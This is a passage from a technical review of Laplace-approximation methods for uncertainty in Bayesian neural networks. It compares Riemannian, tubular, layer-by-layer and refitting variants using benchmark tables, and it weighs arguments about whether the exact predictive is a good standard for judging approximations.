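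The exact predictive is seldom available for a large network, but the training data can help to interpret a disagreement between the linearised and sampled predictives. If the sampled predictive fits the training data much worse than the trained network does, the Gaussian includes weights that are inconsistent with the data, and the disagreement isn't evidence against linearisation. If the sampled predictive fits the training data well and is more uncertain only elsewhere, the linearised predictive may be missing real uncertainty.

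### Samples that follow the loss surface

Laplace diffusion is one way to keep the original network and replace straight steps in weight space with curved ones. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, use another, which treats the training loss $L$ as height above the space of weights. They draw a step $v$ from the usual Laplace Gaussian and use it as the starting velocity of a path across this surface. The path $c(t)$ starts at $\theta^*$ and obeys

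$$\ddot c = -\frac{\nabla L(c)}{1+\lVert\nabla L(c)\rVert^2}\;\dot c^{\top}\,\nabla^2 L(c)\,\dot c.$$

The path is a geodesic, the curved-surface equivalent of a straight line, and the sample is the point it reaches after one unit of time. The path's length along the surface is $\lVert v\rVert$. Climbing uses up some of that length, so the loss can rise by at most $\lVert v\rVert$, whereas a straight step has no such limit.

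This limit also makes the posterior too narrow. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic in one weight, so that the ordinary Gaussian is the true posterior. The table shows where a step of one standard deviation ends.

| Curvature of the loss | Correct standard deviation | End point of the curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

The shrinkage gets worse with more data. Hanlin Yu and colleagues showed in 2024 that approximations with this geometry are too narrow even in the limit of infinite data.

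Bergamin and colleagues tested the method on small classification problems, using the two-dimensional toy dataset banana and six UCI datasets. Each cell below gives two test NLLs, the first with the prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood after training and the second without tuning. The linearised Riemannian version uses the linearised network to compute both the paths and the predictions.

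| Dataset | Trained network | Sampled | Linearised | Riemannian | Linearised Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.88 |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 1.21 / 1.42 | 0.88 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Glass | 2.08 | 1.74 / 2.06 | 1.37 / 1.70 | 1.05 / 0.98 | 1.36 / 1.12 |
| Ionosphere | 1.03 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.29 |
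| Waveform | 1.08 | 0.89 / 1.19 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.46 |
| Australian | 1.31 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.59 |
| Breast cancer | 0.23 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.17 |

The Riemannian version beats linearised Laplace on every dataset and hardly depends on tuning. Without tuning, the linearised NLL rises by 0.08 to 0.33, while the Riemannian NLL changes by less than 0.07. This makes sense because a steep loss shortens steps that a wide prior would otherwise make too long.

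However, the networks had overfitted badly before any averaging. Five of these datasets also appear in the benchmark by Immer and colleagues, where the trained networks had much lower NLLs. On all five, linearised Laplace scored better in that benchmark than the tuned Riemannian version does here. The networks and data splits differ, but the comparison suggests a better trained network and a better choice of prior precision can matter more than curved samples.

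Some of the Riemannian method's gain may also come from what is in effect extra training. On FashionMNIST, with a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 images, the method reduced NLL from 0.541 to 0.472, compared with 0.549 for linearised Laplace. It also raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.3%, which is a large gain for a method meant to add uncertainty. Bergamin and colleagues note that the paths can lead to weights with a lower loss than the starting point. A comparison with the same network trained for longer would help to show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

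Combining curved paths with linearised predictions is less reliable. In a regression test with a gap in the data, the paths in the larger network led to weights that had a lower linearised loss than the trained weights but gave very different predictions from the trained network, and the error bars missed the data. This can happen only if the trained weights do not minimise the linearised loss. If they do, ordinary linearised Laplace is already the exact posterior of the linearised model in regression, so curving the paths can only distort it. Computing each path from a different random subset of the data reduced the problem and lowered the tuned NLL on the banana dataset from 0.42 to 0.30.

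The main obstacle is computation, because each sample requires solving a separate differential equation, and each evaluation needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data. The number of solver steps also grows with the number of weights. The theory requires smooth activations such as tanh, which excludes ReLU networks.

### A tube around a path

*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025), a revised version of the tubular paper with last-layer baselines, describes a method that tries to follow the loss surface with much less computation. The method builds one path of 40 stored weight settings. The path leaves the trained network in a random direction that avoids the 30 directions of highest curvature found there, and gradient steps correct it. To draw a sample, the method picks a random point on the path and adds Gaussian noise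 in roughly those 30 directions. It then recalculates the original network's batch-normalisation statistics and uses that network to make the prediction.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100, averaged over five trained networks. The AUC is for detecting photographs of house numbers.

| Method | NLL | ECE | Out-of-distribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
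| Linearised, last layer | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Linearised, all weights, rank 30 | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
| Tubular | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

The tubular method beats linearised Laplace with all weights uncertain on every measure here, but it is only slightly better than temperature scaling on NLL. Temperature scaling has better NLL and ECE than the tubular method on ImageNet, and tuned linearised Laplace does better than the tubular method on a sine-wave regression problem.

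The path contributes very little on CIFAR-100. In a separate test, sampling only around the trained weights gave an NLL of 0.958, compared with 0.956 for the whole path. Noise in random directions gave a slightly lower NLL than noise in the high-curvature directions, but a worse ECE. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding noise at a scale that David tunes on validation data, rather than from following a curved surface. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, the path made the sampled networks disagree more, but NLL hardly changed.

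### Linearising one layer at a time

Li and colleagues keep the linear approximation but apply it separately at each layer. They start with a Gaussian over the weights and compute the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs. They then linearise the activation function around that mean, treat the result as Gaussian and pass it to the next layer. One forward pass gives the full predictive distribution without computing a Jacobian for each output.

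The layer-by-layer method differs most clearly from full linearisation for a product of two weights. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, with means of 1 and variances of 1, full linearisation gives $w_1w_2$ a variance of 2. The layer-by-layer method also includes the product of the two variances, which gives the exact value of 3. It therefore recovers some of the second-order variance while leaving the mean at the trained network's output.

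But the layer-by-layer calculation assumes that a layer's weights are independent of the activations coming into it, which discards correlations between layers. Suppose the same network has one training target at $x = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior precision of 1. The posterior variance of each weight is 0.50, and a strong negative correlation between the weights keeps their product close to the target. The fully linearised variance at the training input is 0.01. The layer-by-layer calculation ignores the correlation and gives a variance of 1.26, which is larger than even the 0.51 from sampling.

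Li and colleagues can compensate for this by multiplying the predictive variance by a factor chosen on validation data. The next table shows some of their results, which use KFAC for the first two datasets and diagonal covariances for the transformers. DTD contains photographs of textures and ImageNet-R artistic renditions of objects, and the last three are language tasks for GPT-2.

| Task | NLL, sampled | NLL, fully linearised | NLL, layer by layer | Accuracy, fully linearised | Accuracy, layer by layer |
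|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.397 | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| OrganSMNIST (medical scans) | 1.614 | 1.967 | 1.365 | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| DTD | 1.238 | 1.197 | 1.068 | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 1.208 | 1.180 | 1.264 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.814 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.719 | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.219 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 71.0% | 66.5% |

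The gains on the first three datasets are substantial, but they may come largely from the validation-tuned factor, which Li and colleagues describe only for their own method. The layer-by-layer method had the worst NLL of the three methods on ImageNet-R, and it lost accuracy on the language tasks. Its mean logits should match the trained network's, so a likely cause of the lost accuracy is the probit approximation, which rescales each logit separately and can change their order. On 11 regression datasets with full covariances, the layer-by-layer method had a lower average NLL than full linearisation on six, the same on one and a higher one on four. The largest gap in favour of full linearisation was 2.66 against 1.28.

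Averaging more accurately over an approximate posterior doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In another experiment, they replaced the linearised activations with moment matching, which computes the mean and variance of each activation under its Gaussian input instead of using a tangent. Moment matching should be closer to the sampled predictive, but linearising had a lower NLL on all four image datasets tested, for instance 0.435 against 0.463 on FashionMNIST.

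### Refitting instead of averaging

The posterior predictive is also a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \frac{p\big(D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)}{p(D)}.$$

*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) approximates both parts with Laplace's method. It adds a candidate prediction to the training set, refits the model, and calculates the changes in the log-likelihood, the log-prior and the log-determinant of the curvature. An output gets a high probability if the model can fit it with little change. The method refits the original network, so it needs neither a linearisation nor weight samples.

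Refitting for every prediction takes so much computation that, in their tests on real-world data, Rodemann and colleagues restricted the full version to fewer than 500 observations. A cheaper version keeps the original weights. In regression with constant noise, this removes the weight uncertainty altogether. With the GGN, the change in the log-determinant is

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{J(x)\Sigma J(x)^{\top}}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

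which does not depend on $y$. It disappears when the density is normalised, leaving the trained network's own noise distribution. The paper's results match this calculation. On a sine-wave problem, the plain model and the cheap version both had an NLL of 0.316, and their 95% intervals both covered 91% of test points. The refitted version matched the exact Laplace result, with an NLL of 0.307 and 92% coverage.

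On seven of eight UCI regression datasets, both versions had a lower NLL than the Laplace baseline, whose 50% intervals were far too wide and covered 87% to 100% of test points. The version without refitting did better than the refitted one on all seven, so narrower intervals probably explain the gains better than refitting does. On the eighth dataset, Liver Disorders, the NLL was 1.68 for the Laplace baseline, 2.74 for the refitted version and 5.94 for the version without refitting, whose 95% intervals covered only 49% of test points. Rodemann and colleagues used a last-layer posterior for their method in these experiments, and the predicted mean is already linear in the last-layer weights, so the results give little evidence about strongly curved networks.

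### The exact predictive may be diffuse

Methods that follow the network more faithfully are meant to approximate the exact predictive better. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, question whether this is worth doing for overparameterised networks. They suggest that approximate methods, including linearised Laplace, often predict better than more faithful ones. On this view, linearisation may work well because it departs from the exact predictive.

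They study regression networks with one hidden layer and replace the continuous prior on the hidden weights with a finite list of candidates. For each candidate the model is linear in its remaining weights, so the exact predictive is a mixture of Gaussians:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}\big(y;\,\mu_j(x),\,s_j^2(x)\big).$$

The weight $\pi_j$ is proportional to candidate $j$'s prior probability times its marginal likelihood. With 200,000 candidates drawn from a Gaussian, the mixture often had several distinct peaks. For some networks with ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed significantly. A Gaussian around one solution would miss most of that variety.

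Fisher and Marzouk then constructed 1,000 candidates that should all have nearly the highest possible marginal likelihood. The predictive variance did not shrink as the training set, the input dimension and the network grew in proportion, and in their experiments it increased. They conclude that the prior may continue to influence the predictions of such networks even as the training set grows.

This is a serious objection to treating the exact predictive as the standard for judging approximations, but the evidence comes from an unfavourable setting. In the scaling experiment, the training set had only 0.7 examples per input dimension, which is too few to determine even an ordinary linear regression. The constructed candidates also depend on the training targets, so the distribution over them is not a genuine prior. A more structured prior might give a much narrower predictive.

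The objection also concerns spread among constructed candidates that fit the training data equally well but disagree at new inputs. The spread that ruins sampled Laplace predictions is different, because the Laplace Gaussian includes weights that do not even fit the training data. This is an error in the approximate posterior, not a property of exact Bayesian inference.

In the two small problems where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provided a reference, the tanh classifier and the sine wave with a gap, linearisation worked because its predictive distribution stayed close to the exact one. We don't know whether it works for the same reason in large networks, because nobody can compute their exact predictive distribution.
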